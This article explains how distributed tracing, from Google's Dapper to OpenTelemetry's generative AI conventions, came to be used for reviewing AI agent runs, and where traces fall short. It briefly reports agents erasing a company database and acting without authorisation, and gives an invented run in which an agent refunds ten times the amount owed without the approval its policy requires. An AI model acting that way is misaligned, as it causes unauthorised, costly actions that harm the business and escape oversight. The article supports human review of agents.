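# Distributed tracing views as the template for reviewing AI agent runs

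## Spans and trace trees in Google's Dapper

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in repeated steps, choosing and calling tools such as a database query, a web search or a file editor. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the request to the final answer. Agents can do damage faster than anyone can step in. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reported that Cursor, a coding agent, erased a company's data in nine seconds. Working out what happened can then take months. Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz (2026), in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, cited two people briefed on the matter who said that OpenAI was still trying to establish everything its agents had done in September 2026, two months after it disclosed the accidental hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts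 Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) reported that OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations and was going through roughly 50 petabytes of data.

A reviewer must judge whether an agent's decisions in a run were sound. Most available tools give the reviewer a trace, which is a set of records, one for each operation in the run. Each record, called a span, has a name, a start time, an end time and a pointer to the operation that called it. The pointers arrange the spans into a tree, which the tool usually draws as a waterfall chart, with one bar per span along a time axis. This design predates AI agents and comes from Dapper, which Google built to find out why some requests to its web services were slow. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes the system after more than two years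 of use.

### One request across five servers

The Dapper paper explains the design with a small service of five servers. Server A, the front end, takes the user's request. It passes work to two middle-tier servers, B and C, by remote procedure call (RPC), a function call that one program makes to another, usually on a different machine. B can reply at once, but C first needs work from two back-end servers, D and E. When both have answered, C replies to A, and A replies to the user.

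Each server's log covers only that server's part of a request. It might contain a call that took 80 milliseconds, with nothing to connect the call to a particular user's request at the front end. Dapper makes the connection with three identifiers. The trace identifier is the same for all work on one request. The span identifier belongs to a single operation, normally one RPC. The parent identifier is the span identifier of the operation that made the call. The first operation has no parent, and its record is the root span.

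The table shows the five spans for the request. The identifiers and times are illustrative. Dapper's real identifiers are 64-bit integers, so two are very unlikely to be the same. All five spans would also share one trace identifier, such as 7001.

| Operation | Span identifier | Parent identifier | Start (ms) | End (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A handles the user's request | 1 | none | 0 | 100 |
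| A calls B | 2 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| A calls C | 3 | 1 | 5 | 95 |
| C calls D | 4 | 3 | 10 | 25 |
| C calls E | 5 | 3 | 10 | 90 |

To rebuild the request, software first gathers every span with trace identifier 7001, in whatever order they arrive. It puts span 1, which has no parent, at the top. Spans 2 and 3 go beneath span 1, their parent, and spans 4 and 5 go beneath span 3, their parent. The software doesn't use the timestamps to build the tree, and no server has to hold the whole tree.

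Sigelman and colleagues describe the link between parent and child spans as causal, which is true in the narrow sense that C worked on the request because A called C. The link does not record why A made the call. In an ordinary web service, an engineer can look up the reason in the program code.

A typical span combines records from two machines, the caller and the callee, whose clocks may disagree. Dapper's analysis tools use the order of events to limit the resulting timestamp error. The caller must send a request before the callee receives it, and the callee must send the reply before the caller receives it, so the caller's two timestamps set bounds on the callee's.

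### How the identifiers travel and where the spans go

The tree is correct only if each server receives the right identifiers with the work. Google's engineers put the code that passes them along into a few libraries that nearly all of the company's programs already used, so most developers never had to think about tracing. Passing the identifiers along is called context propagation, and code that creates spans while a program runs is called instrumentation.

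In the five-server example, when the user's request reaches A, the library creates a trace identifier and a root span. It stores the trace identifier and the root span's identifier in a small container called the trace context, which it attaches to the thread handling the request. When A calls C, the RPC library opens a new span with the root as its parent and sends the trace and span identifiers to C with the call. The library on C places them in the context of C's own thread. When C then calls D, the current span's identifier becomes the parent identifier for D's span. If a program defers some work, the library stores the context with that work and restores it when the work runs.

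Developers had to write some of the trace propagation by hand in 40 C++ and 33 Java applications, out of thousands, typically because the program passed control in a way Dapper's libraries could not follow. A very small number of programs communicated outside the standard RPC system and did not support tracing.

In Dapper, each machine writes its spans to a local log file. A background program collects them, and the collection system stores them in Bigtable, a Google database, with one row per trace and one column per span. Spans took a median of under 15 seconds to get from the running program to the database. The 98th-percentile delay was under two minutes about three-quarters of the time, but could grow to many hours the rest of the time.

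Dapper collects spans separately from the servers' replies, for two reasons. The first is size. Traces with thousands of spans were not uncommon, and a span took up 426 bytes on average, so a thousand of them come to about 426 kilobytes. Replies in such systems were often smaller than ten kilobytes, so adding the tracing data to them would have distorted the delays that the engineers wanted to measure. The second reason is that many programs reply to their caller before all of their own back ends have finished, so spans from the slower back ends would have missed the reply.

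### Finding the slow service at negligible cost

Ben Sigelman, the Dapper paper's first author, recalled the original problem in an interview for Software Engineering Daily's *Distributed Tracing* (2018). Around 2004, Google was splitting its services into small pieces. Developers could see that some transactions in their service were slow, but not where the time went or why. A single web search might involve thousands of machines, with separate services for advertisements, spelling, images and news. An engineer looking at the total delay might not know which services had taken part that week. Other teams had built most of them, and the cause might be an unrelated application that shared a machine with one of them.

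In the table above, the user waits 100 milliseconds, and for 80 of them C is waiting for E. If the team that runs B made its server ten times faster, the user would gain nothing, since A would still be waiting for C. Sigelman said that groups at Google had spent several engineer-years on useless improvements like this. Engineers call the steps that hold up the reply the critical path. In *Distributed Latency Profiling through Critical Path Tracing*, a later account from Google, Eaton, Stewart and colleagues rate distributed tracing well above per-service averages for finding the critical path, because a trace shows which services worked in parallel and which had to wait for others. They add that most tracing covers the calls between services by default and leaves out the components inside each service. A search service can have a hundred times as many important internal components as outside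 calls, and recording them all would make traces larger by orders of magnitude.

The span suits this kind of question because every span records a duration. Sigelman gave another reason for using it in the Software Engineering Daily interview. Developers found tracing hard to understand, and having one simple concept made it easier, even where a single timestamped event would have been enough. He said the model had worked well for interactive services, where typical delays matter a great deal, but that people tracing work that takes minutes had sometimes chosen other models.

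Dapper also had to add little overhead. Its team expected service owners to switch off any tool that slowed them down, and some of Google's services were so finely tuned that even slight monitoring was noticeable. Creating and closing a root span took only 204 nanoseconds, but writing spans to disk added more overhead, which accumulated because a search query sets off work on many machines. When Sigelman and colleagues traced every request on a web search cluster, average latency (the time to answer) rose by 16.3% and throughput fell by 1.48%. Tracing one request in two reduced the latency increase to 9.4%, one in eight to 4.12%, and one in sixteen to 2.12%, which was within the measurement error of 2.5%.

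The first production version of Dapper traced, on average, one request in 1,024. At that rate, the team could not detect any slowdown. Even so, Google's clusters produced more than a terabyte of trace data a day, and the collection system had to discard some of it. The system chose what to discard by trace identifier, so it kept or dropped whole traces.

### Payloads, annotations and sampling

Dapper recorded the name of each RPC method but not the payload, meaning the content of the request and the reply. The designers knew that patterns in the payloads might have explained some of the slow requests. But payloads could also contain information that engineers working on performance had no right to see, and the team treated privacy as non-negotiable. A Dapper trace of the five-server request would therefore show that C called a certain method on E and waited 80 milliseconds, but not what C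 asked for or whether E's answer was right. That gap is tolerable when looking for the cause of a delay. It matters more when reviewing an agent, because the payloads are the prompts, tool arguments and tool results, which is where a reviewer would look for a bad decision.

Developers could add any information they chose to a trace as annotations. An annotation was either a timestamped line of text, such as a note that a cache did not hold the requested item, or a named value. Applications had added at least one annotation to 70% of spans and 90% of traces. Because annotations were optional, a span's content depended on what developers had chosen to record. Dapper also limited the total volume of annotations in each span to protect users from accidental over-logging. The average span took up 426 bytes, including identifiers and timings, which is enough space for about 70 words of English.

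Dapper used sampling, which means it kept traces of only some requests. The busiest services sampled as few as one in 10,000, and new users often asked whether they could trust an analysis based on so few. Sigelman and colleagues replied that in a high-volume service, a notable pattern that occurs once will occur thousands of times. For example, if a fault affects one request in a million, a service with 20,000 requests a second handles about 1.7 billion a day and has the fault some 1,700 times. Sampling one request in 1,024 would still record it once or twice a day. A service with 20 requests a second would have the same fault only once or twice a day, and at the same sampling rate an engineer would wait about 20 months for a trace of it.

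The Dapper team recognised this and was moving to a scheme that set a target number of traces per unit of time, so that quiet services would sample a larger share of their requests. The team noted that services with only dozens of requests a second could trace every request without too much overhead. Sigelman later criticised sampling more harshly than the paper had. He told Software Engineering Daily that random sampling had "really crippled" Dapper for products like Google Checkout, because people buy things far less often than they search, and that data lost to sampling cannot be recovered.

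Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *The Benefit of Hindsight*, argue that sampling like Dapper's is likely to miss a given failure even in a large system. Dapper decided whether to trace a request when it arrived, a method known as head sampling. Nobody can tell at that point whether the request will go wrong, so with a sampling rate of 0.1%, a given failure has a 0.1% chance of leaving a trace. Tail sampling means tracing every request and choosing which traces to keep after the requests finish. This catches the failures but brings back the overhead that Dapper's designers were avoiding. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, tail sampling with OpenTelemetry, an open-source tracing framework, halved an application's throughput. Their own system, Hindsight, holds all trace data briefly in each machine's memory and collects it only when a program detects a symptom such as an error code or an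 unusually long delay. This adds only nanoseconds of work for each piece of trace data, but it works only if software can recognise a symptom soon after the event.

The Dapper paper's defence of sampling holds for its intended question, why a class of requests is slow, because an engineer can use any example of the class to answer it. The paper describes users working this way in Dapper's own interface. They picked a service and a measure of cost, sorted the recurring patterns of execution, looked at a histogram and only then opened a sample trace from the slow end. The argument doesn't help someone who has to account for one particular request, as a reviewer of an agent run usually does.

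### Limits, faults and forerunners

Sigelman and colleagues acknowledged limitations in the model. It assumed that a server works on one traced request at a time, but some programs save effort by handling several requests together, for instance when they write to disk. Since a span belongs to only one trace, one request then appears responsible for the whole batch, and the work is missing from the others' traces. Large offline jobs were also difficult to trace because they do not begin with a user's request, so someone has to decide which unit of work a trace should represent.

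Dapper was also better at locating a slowdown than at explaining it. A request may be slow only because others were ahead of it in a queue, and those requests are recorded in separate traces. In the five-server example, the trace shows an engineer that E was slow but not why. The paper suggests that programs could report the length of their queues in annotations, but developers would again have to foresee what an investigator will need.

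Dapper's builders judged that it had helped find some faults but had generally been more useful for improving performance and understanding how complex systems behave, though they offer no measured comparison. The best-documented case in the paper is the team behind Ads Review, the service that checks advertisements against Google's policies. The team estimated that Dapper data helped it improve latency by two orders of magnitude. It also found mistakes in its programs, which were sending some queries to the master copy of a database when a read-only copy would have sufficed and used fewer resources. Elsewhere at Google, engineers used traces to check that applications handling sensitive data did not communicate with unauthorised components. Traces can reveal mistakes like these without any payload, because the fault lies in which program called which. However, a correct call that returned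 a wrong answer would look the same in a trace as one that returned the right answer.

Earlier research systems had divided along similar lines. Magpie, a 2003 Microsoft project by Barham, Isaacs and colleagues, focused mainly on performance. It assembled an audit trail for each request from logs on several machines and looked for requests whose resource use departed from a model of normal behaviour. X-Trace, a 2007 system by Fonseca, Porter and colleagues, works much like Dapper. It sent task, parent and operation identifiers along with each network message and gathered the reports separately. Fonseca and colleagues warned that X-Trace would often show the effect of a problem without its cause, that a lost report could look like a failure, and that a tree cannot naturally represent several requests that merge into one.

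Chen, Fratkin and colleagues built Pinpoint, the oldest of the three, to find faults. It tagged real client requests as they passed through a system, used a separate failure detector to sort them into successes and failures, and then looked for components that the failed requests had in common. When they planted faults in a test application, Pinpoint identified the faulty components with high accuracy and few false alarms. It could do so because the detector had already established, independently of the trace, which requests failed. At Google, a separate service did part of that job by collecting exception reports, and it added trace and span identifiers when an exception fell within a sampled trace. That service would have missed a request that returned a wrong answer on time and raised no exception.

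## From Zipkin and Jaeger to agent observability tools

Google did not release Dapper's code, but the 2010 paper gave other companies enough detail to copy the design. Engineers at Twitter built a basic version during an internal hack week, which the company released as open source in 2012 under the name Zipkin. Twitter's *Distributed Systems Tracing with Zipkin* compares it to a performance profiler for the back end of a website. Like Dapper, Zipkin decided whether to sample a request when it arrived, then passed a few identifiers to every service that handled it. Its web page used the layout of a waterfall chart, with the services listed down the left and the time spent in each drawn against a scale along the top.

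Twitter's examples of what Zipkin found are all causes of delay: unnecessary cache requests, slow database queries and badly set timeouts. Cole's *An Introduction to Distributed Tracing and Zipkin* describes tracing systems in general as offering queries and charts "focused on latency". Cole adds that traces have other uses, such as finding which programs still call a service that is due for removal. According to Cole, tracing systems usually keep their data for days. That is long enough to investigate a slow service, but a reviewer may have to account for an agent run from two months ago.

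When different people write the two programs at either end of a call, they need to agree on where the identifiers go. Google had avoided this problem by using the same few libraries nearly everywhere. Zipkin solved it by putting the identifiers in named headers on each web request, such as X-B3-TraceId. B3 stands for Big Brother Bird, Zipkin's original name. Packt's *Five shades of tracing* describes these headers as a de facto standard, though Google and Amazon each launched a commercial tracing service in 2016 with its own format.

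### Jaeger and traces that are not trees

Uber's first widely used tracing system, Merckx, recorded the operations inside one large Python program as a tree. An engineer could search it for requests that took more than two seconds and held a database transaction open for more than 500 milliseconds. But Merckx had no context propagation, so when the program called another service, the record stopped at the call. This became a serious limitation as Uber grew from around 500 services in late 2015 to more than 2,000 by early 2017 (Uber, 2017).

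In 2015 Uber built Dapper-style identifiers into its own system for remote calls. It stored the spans in Zipkin's format and displayed them in Zipkin's interface, and this prototype grew into Jaeger. Getting services to use it was harder than at Google or Twitter, because most of Uber's core services did not use the new call system and were written in four languages. The tracing team, which began with two engineers, spent months writing libraries for those services.

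Jaeger also changed Dapper's sampling. A fixed rate was too low for quiet hours and too high for busy ones, so Jaeger's libraries got the rate from the central system, which could adjust it as traffic changed.

The team eventually dropped Zipkin's data model because it didn't support structured, timestamped notes within a span or let a span point to more than one earlier span, and Uber wanted both. A trace with such pointers is a directed acyclic graph, a set of items joined by one-way arrows that never lead back to where they started. A tree is the special case in which each item has at most one parent. Jaeger's new interface could draw a trace as a graph or as a critical path, but its default view was still a sequence along a time axis.

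Uber released Jaeger's back end as open source in April 2017. That September, the project joined the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source software for running services across many machines. It reached the foundation's top level, called graduation, in October 2019.

### OpenTracing, OpenCensus and their merger

By then engineers had several tracing systems to choose from, and switching between them meant rewriting the code that created the spans. Sigelman (2016), a co-author of the OpenTracing project, called this code complex, fragile and hard to maintain. Someone writing an open-source package, such as a database library, also could not know which tracing system the finished program would use. OpenTracing gave developers a standard set of functions to call, and each tracing system could supply its own code behind those functions. The project joined the CNCF in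 October 2016.

The OpenTracing specification defines a trace as a directed acyclic graph of spans, connected by two types of reference. "ChildOf" means that the parent depends on the child in some way, as when a server waits for a database to answer. "FollowsFrom" means that the parent caused the child but does not depend on its result, as when a server puts an email in a queue and moves on. Dapper's parent identifier did not distinguish between the two.

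The specification also allows the caller and the callee in a remote call to have separate spans, whereas Dapper normally merged the two machines' records into one. It suggests that later versions might connect spans that were processed in one batch or stuck in the same queue, two situations that Dapper could not represent.

Google had meanwhile started OpenCensus, which overlapped with OpenTracing. According to CNCF's *Jaeger FAQ* (2018), OpenTracing defined functions but left their implementation open, while OpenCensus supplied working libraries that collected both traces and metrics (measurements such as request counts). In spring 2019 the two projects agreed to merge into OpenTelemetry, to end what the CNCF later described as a community split. Josephsen (2019) reported that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, had opened a working group at about the same time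 on a common header for trace identifiers. Programs that follow the resulting standard, W3C Trace Context, can pass trace identifiers to each other even when they use different vendors' tools.

OpenTelemetry kept Dapper's span, parent identifier and shared trace identifier. Its *Tracing API* specifies a 16-byte trace identifier, twice the length of Dapper's, and a "sampled" flag that is sent with it. Most of the other changes give separate names to things that Dapper combined or left out. The table draws on Jaeger's *Terminology*, which matches Jaeger's terms to OpenTelemetry's.

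| What the record holds | Dapper | OpenTracing and Jaeger | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named value, such as a customer number | Annotation | Tag | Attribute |
| A timestamped note within a span | Annotation | Span log | Span event |
| A relation to another span | Parent identifier | Reference, marked as child-of or follows-from | Parent identifier, plus optional span links |
| The two sides of a remote call | Usually one span | Can be two spans | Two spans, which a field called span kind marks as client and server |

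A span link points to another span without making it the parent. Dapper had to assign a batched disk write to a single request, but with links, the write's span can point to every request in the batch. Links can have attributes but have no fixed types, so OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for tracing compatibility components* requires software that converts OpenTracing data to store the old type, child-of or follows-from, as a link attribute.

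OpenTelemetry's maintainers archived OpenTracing in January 2022 and OpenCensus in July 2023. OpenTelemetry had reached incubation, the CNCF's middle level, in 2021, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenTelemetry Pushes Deeper into Cloud Observability* (2026). It graduated on 21 May 2026, by which time it had more than 12,000 contributors from over 2,800 companies, according to CNCF's *Cloud Native Computing Foundation Announces OpenTelemetry's Graduation* (2026).

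Graduation requires wide production use, documented governance, stable interfaces and an independent security audit. It is evidence that a company can rely on the software, but the criteria do not cover how well a trace describes an AI agent. In its article on the graduation, OpenTelemetry called its conventions for generative AI "emerging" and listed agent workflows among the areas that still needed work.

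### How agent tools adapted the trace

Langfuse is a tool for monitoring applications built on language models. Langfuse's *Tracing* defines a trace as a structured record of what an application did for a single request, and tells readers who already know conventional tracing that they can skim. Each step is recorded as an observation, which works like a span but also has an input and an output. For a call to a language model, these are normally the full prompt or message history and the model's answer. For a tool call, they are the arguments and the returned value. Dapper's designers had deliberately left such inputs and outputs out of its traces.

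Other tools kept the same basic arrangement. LangSmith, made by LangChain, calls the record of each step a "run", so a run there is one operation, not the whole execution of an agent. Arize Phoenix uses OpenInference, a set of conventions for labelling OpenTelemetry spans. OpenLLMetry is a set of libraries that produce OpenTelemetry spans from calls to language models. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents, also records traces made up of spans.

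The next table compares Dapper with Langfuse and the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building agents. Anthropic describes the SDK's spans in its developer documentation.

| | Dapper | Langfuse | Claude Agent SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of record | Span | Observation | Span |
| Nesting | Tree of remote calls | Tree of steps | Model and tool spans sit under the turn they belong to; a subagent's spans sit under the tool call that started it |
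| Typed steps | None; the span has the name of the called method | Model call ("generation"), retrieval, tool call, and "span" for anything else | Turn, model request, tool call, wait for permission, tool execution, and optionally hooks (a user's own scripts) |
| Content of requests and replies | Not recorded | Input and output on each observation | Off by default |
| Grouping of several traces | None | Session | Session identifier on each span |
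| Relation to OpenTelemetry | Ancestor | Accepts OpenTelemetry traces | Exports OpenTelemetry traces |

Typed steps make a long trace easier to search. In a trace of 20 observations, a reviewer can filter for the model calls and see where the agent had a choice. But the type only labels an operation as, for example, a model call or a tool call, not as a decision to refund a customer or ignore a warning.

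Sessions exist because people often talk to an agent more than once about the same matter. Langfuse's documentation gives the example of a customer who asks a support chatbot why there were two charges this month, then asks for a refund of the duplicate, then asks when the money will arrive. Langfuse recommends recording each request as its own trace and grouping the three in a session. A reviewer who opened only the second trace would see a refund without the conversation that established the double charge, unless the message history was in the model's input. Langfuse acknowledges that a trace can cover too little to show the context or so much that a failure is hard to find.

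LangSmith and Langfuse both accept spans over OpenTelemetry's transmission protocol, OTLP. *OpenTelemetry Tracing*, Docker's documentation for its agent program, gives the addresses for each. It also warns that the two products accept only traces, so a developer who wants to store metrics and logs needs to send them elsewhere.

### Why the makers chose tracing

Much of what the makers have written about this choice concerns the systems their customers already run. When Anthropic announced trace export for its developer platform, it said that customers already sending traces from Claude Code, its coding agent, to a monitoring tool could now see their other agents there too. It added that data from Claude and from other companies' models would work in the same dashboards. In the CNCF's announcement, the chief executive of Honeycomb, a monitoring company, similarly said that OpenTelemetry's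 shared vocabulary had settled what the company would build its AI features on.

Individual developers have found the same convenience. Galliart (2026), in *How to Trace Multi-Agent AI Swarms with Jaeger v2*, used Jaeger v2 to follow a coding system in which one agent plans, another writes the code and another reviews it. Galliart thought reading the log was enough for one agent but not for five. Staric (2026), in *"Dev X used 200k tokens with Opus" is not telemetry*, had written a script to collect usage data from a team's coding agents, but threw it away after learning that Claude Code and GitHub Copilot already produced OpenTelemetry data. Keeping the script would have meant maintaining the format and the logins and keeping up with every name change.

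Another documented reason is that one trace can cover both an agent and the services around it. Suppose a shop's web application receives a customer's request, opens a span and starts an agent through the Claude Agent SDK. The SDK passes the application's trace and span identifiers to the agent, so the agent's first span becomes a child of the application's span. If the agent runs a command that produces more spans, those appear under the agent's tool call. An engineer can follow the request from the web page to the command in a single tree. Anthropic's announcement describes the benefit as seeing "which service a slow or failed step came from", and Google built Dapper to answer the same question.

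The toolmakers say less about whether a tree is the right shape for an agent run. In the CNCF's announcement, Juraci Paixão Kröhling, chief executive of the monitoring company OllyGarden, says that generative AI systems are distributed systems and raise the same questions of latency, reliability and cost. According to Langfuse's documentation, the tree mirrors the application's execution. Neither statement directly explains the format's appeal, but it is reasonable to infer that toolmakers liked it because an agent calls a tool and waits for the result, much as server A called server C and waited.

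The comparison also fails when a reviewer needs to know which steps depended on which. In the Claude Agent SDK, model requests and tool calls within a turn are all children of the same span. Suppose the model asks for an order record, the tool returns it, and a second model request uses it to decide on a refund. The second request depends on the tool's result, and the tool call depends on the first request, but the parent pointers show only that all three steps happened in the same turn. The reviewer has to work out the dependencies from the timing and, if someone recorded it, the text.

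Two companies go further and present traces as a way to judge agents. In the CNCF's announcement, a director at Amazon Web Services said that developers using its AgentCore service "see inside their agents' decisions" through OpenTelemetry. Anthropic, in its announcement, advises customers to review an agent's traces and give the agent more access as it proves reliable. Neither company offers evidence that people can tell a reliable agent from an unreliable one by reviewing traces.

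The default settings make the advice harder to follow. Unless a developer changes them, spans from the Claude Agent SDK contain durations, model names, tool names and usually token counts, but not what the agent read or wrote. Docker's agent also leaves message content out by default, because conversations routinely contain personal information, secrets and internal documents. With these settings, a reviewer could see that an agent called a refund tool and that the call took two seconds, but not how much it refunded or to whom.

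### Trace export by model developers

Outside toolmakers can record only the parts of an agent that they can reach. LangChain's *Trace with Claude Managed Agents* describes how LangSmith traces agents on Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent for the customer. LangSmith wraps the customer's connection to the service and captures the main session's events. It does not yet follow the separate stream that carries subagents' work, so a reviewer would see that the main agent had delegated a task but not how the subagent carried it out.

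Model developers have themselves begun to export spans. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (14 October 2026) announced a public beta of trace export for Managed Agents, direct calls to Claude models, and Anthropic's software kits. For the first two, a customer enters a destination in Anthropic's console, and Anthropic sends each agent turn, model call and tool use there as part of a standard trace, with its latency, token counts and identifiers. The software kits export traces without that step.

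The announcement lists general monitoring products such as Grafana Cloud, Datadog and Splunk as destinations alongside Langfuse, LangSmith and Arize. Daws (2026), in *Anthropic adds Databricks MLflow for native Claude traces*, reported another addition three weeks later. Customers can therefore change the tool that displays their traces without changing the code that creates them. In the CNCF's announcement, Michele Mancioppi, an OpenTelemetry maintainer, described this as a shift in how monitoring companies compete, from having the best data to doing the most with data that everyone has.

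Anthropic had been adding the same kind of export to its finished products. Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* describes traces from Claude Code that connect each user prompt to the model requests and tool executions it triggers. This feature is also in beta, and its span names may change between releases, which could break a reviewer's saved searches. According to Staric, GitHub Copilot also sends traces, and its command-line and editor versions now produce the same data.

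Anthropic describes the spans exported by the Claude add-ins for Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook as audit telemetry. Auditing is much closer to a reviewer's purpose than finding slow services is. The add-ins send one tree of spans for each user turn, covering the prompt, model calls, tool executions and any compaction (shortening earlier conversation to fit the model's limits). Each uploaded file has its own span outside that tree, so a reviewer checking which documents Claude had been given would have to look beyond the turn's waterfall.

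## How an agent run is recorded under the OpenTelemetry generative AI conventions

One tool can search traces from several companies' agents only if the spans use the same names. If one library labels the model "model_name" and another labels it "llm", a search for either label misses the other library's calls. OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions define the name of each kind of span, the attributes it should have and what each attribute means. *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* lists separate conventions for model calls, agents, metrics and events, as well as for four providers (Anthropic, Azure AI Inference, AWS Bedrock and OpenAI) and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools.

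### An invented refund run

In an invented example, a customer tells an online shop that it charged $48 twice for one order and asks for the duplicate charge back. The shop's agent has three tools: get_orders looks up the customer's orders, search_policy searches the shop's refund rules, and issue_refund pays money back. The run takes 48 seconds and produces eight spans with the same trace identifier.

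| Span | Identifier | Parent | Start (s) | End (s) | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| invoke_agent | 1 | none | 0 | 48.0 | The whole run |
| chat 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 9.0 | The model reads the request and asks for the customer's orders |
| get_orders | 3 | 1 | 9.0 | 10.2 | Returns order 5501, for $48, and order 5502, for $480 |
| chat 2 | 4 | 1 | 10.2 | 24.2 | The model picks order 5502, the wrong one, and asks for the refund policy |
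| search_policy | 5 | 1 | 24.2 | 32.2 | Returns a rule that refunds above $100 need approval |
| chat 3 | 6 | 1 | 32.2 | 44.0 | The model asks for a $480 refund on order 5502 without getting approval |
| issue_refund | 7 | 1 | 44.0 | 44.12 | Refunds $480 |
| chat 4 | 8 | 1 | 44.12 | 48.0 | The model tells the customer that the refund has gone through |

The shop has paid out ten times what the customer asked for, without the approval its policy requires. Yet no span has an error status, because every model call returned an answer and every tool ran without a technical fault.

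The table uses shortened names. Under the conventions, all four model calls would be named "chat" followed by the model's name, so a reviewer would have to tell them apart by their times or identifiers. The tool spans would have names such as "execute_tool get_orders". The tree has only two levels, so the order of the seven calls comes from the timestamps.

### Types of span

OpenTelemetry gives each type of operation a fixed name, stored in the `gen_ai.operation.name` attribute. The table covers the six types that matter most for agent runs. It draws on OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*.

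| Operation name | What the span records | Span kind | Provider name |
|---|---|---|---|
| create_agent | Setting up an agent, usually on a remote service | Client | Required |
| invoke_agent | One execution of an agent | Client if the agent runs on a remote service, internal if it runs in the caller's own process | Required |
| invoke_workflow | A process that coordinates several agents or other AI operations | Internal | Not listed |
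| chat | One call to a model | Client, or internal if the model runs in the caller's own process | Required |
| retrieval | A search for relevant material in a database or search system | Client | Required where applicable |
| execute_tool | One tool call | Internal | Not listed |

A client span records a call to something outside the program, and an internal span records work inside it. An invoke_agent span can be either kind, which affects how many of the agent's steps a reviewer can expect to find beneath it. If the shop's agent ran on AWS Bedrock Agents, a remote service, the shop's code would create a client span for the call and receive the final answer. The seven steps would run on Amazon's machines and appear in the trace only if the service exported them. If the shop built its agent with LangChain or CrewAI, which run inside the shop's program, the invoke_agent span would be internal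 and the same program could record every step. The invoke_agent span in the example run is internal.

An operation can fit more than one span type. The search_policy call is a tool call, because the model chose it from a list of tools, but it also searches for relevant text. In the example, it is an execute_tool span. Another library might put a retrieval span beneath it, or record only the retrieval.

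Workflows are recorded even less consistently. Under the OpenTelemetry conventions, libraries should create an invoke_workflow span only when they can reliably distinguish a workflow from a single agent. The CrewAI framework has a separate concept for a group of agents, called a crew, so its spans should use invoke_workflow. The ADK framework treats the coordinator of several agents as another agent, so its spans should use invoke_agent. Two companies could therefore build the same three-agent system and get differently labelled traces, and a search for workflows would find only one of them.

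A search for `chat`, the usual operation name for model calls, can also miss some of them. Calls that generate an answer may instead be named `generate_content`, for models that handle several media, or `text_completion`, for an older style of interface. A reviewer who wants to find every call in which a model produced output needs to search for all three names.

Tool spans also depend more on the developer than model spans do, because an application's own code often runs the tools directly. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans by hand for any tool calls that automatic instrumentation does not cover.

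### Required, recommended and opt-in attributes

Each attribute has a requirement level for each type of span. Instrumentation must record "required" attributes, and must record "conditionally required" ones when a stated condition holds, such as the value being available. It should normally record "recommended" attributes, and should record "opt-in" attributes only if the user has asked for them.

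The operation name is required on every type of span in the table, and the provider's name is required on spans for model calls, agent creation and agent invocation. The requested model's name is conditionally required. Token counts, the temperature setting (which controls how varied a model's answers are) and the reason the model stopped writing are recommended. All of the run's text is opt-in: the system instructions, the messages sent to and returned by the model, the definitions of the available tools, and each tool's arguments and result.

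These levels suit a team that wants to know how often it calls each provider and what the calls cost. A reviewer of the refund run would depend almost entirely on opt-in attributes for the two order prices, the $100 rule and the amount refunded.

Tool spans have especially few required attributes. In the version before 1.41, the only required attribute for a successful tool call was the operation name. The tool's name was recommended, both as an attribute and as part of the span's name. The database company Greptime (2026) reports that version 1.41 requires the span's name to include the tool's name.

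The instrumentation records the provider's name as best it can, and OpenTelemetry warns that this may not be the model's actual provider. Many companies offer their models through an interface that copies OpenAI's, so a library written for OpenAI's interface may record "openai" for a model that another company hosts. A reviewer can find which model made a decision in the chat span, which has separate attributes for the model requested and the model that produced the response. The invoke_agent span is less useful for this. Its definition in the earlier version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* listed both models, but the two definitions that replaced it list only the one requested.

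Every type of span must have an `error.type` attribute if its operation ends in an error. The value is a short code, such as "timeout" or "500", from the provider, the client library or the program's own exception. The refund tool in the example did not fail, so its span does not have this attribute.

Viewing tools can require more attributes than the conventions do. Honeycomb's Agent Timeline view requires an operation name, an agent name and a conversation identifier, and its documentation says that every span in a conversation must have the identifier. The conventions conditionally require the conversation identifier on model calls and agent invocations, but they do not list it for tool spans. A developer could follow the conventions exactly and still need to add attributes before Honeycomb could group the tool calls with the rest of the run.

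### Two spans with and without content capture

The next table lists the attributes of two spans from the refund run. The provider, the model and the token counts are invented too. Without content capture, a reviewer would see only the rows marked "yes".

| Span | Attribute | Value | Present without content capture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| chat 2 | `gen_ai.operation.name` | chat | Yes |
| chat 2 | `gen_ai.provider.name` | example_ai | Yes |
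| chat 2 | `gen_ai.request.model` | example-model | Yes |
| chat 2 | `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | tool_call | Yes |
| chat 2 | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` | 1,850 | Yes |
| chat 2 | `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | 610 | Yes |
| chat 2 | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Help customers with orders and refunds, and follow the refund policy | No |
| chat 2 | `gen_ai.input.messages` | The customer's request, the call to get_orders, and the two orders it returned | No |
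| chat 2 | `gen_ai.output.messages` | A sentence choosing order 5502, and a call to search_policy | No |
| issue_refund | `gen_ai.operation.name` | execute_tool | Yes |
| issue_refund | `gen_ai.tool.name` | issue_refund | Yes |
| issue_refund | `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | call_3 | Yes |
| issue_refund | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Order 5502, $480 | No |
| issue_refund | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Refund completed | No |

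The "yes" rows would be the same if the agent had refunded the correct $48, apart from small differences in the token counts.

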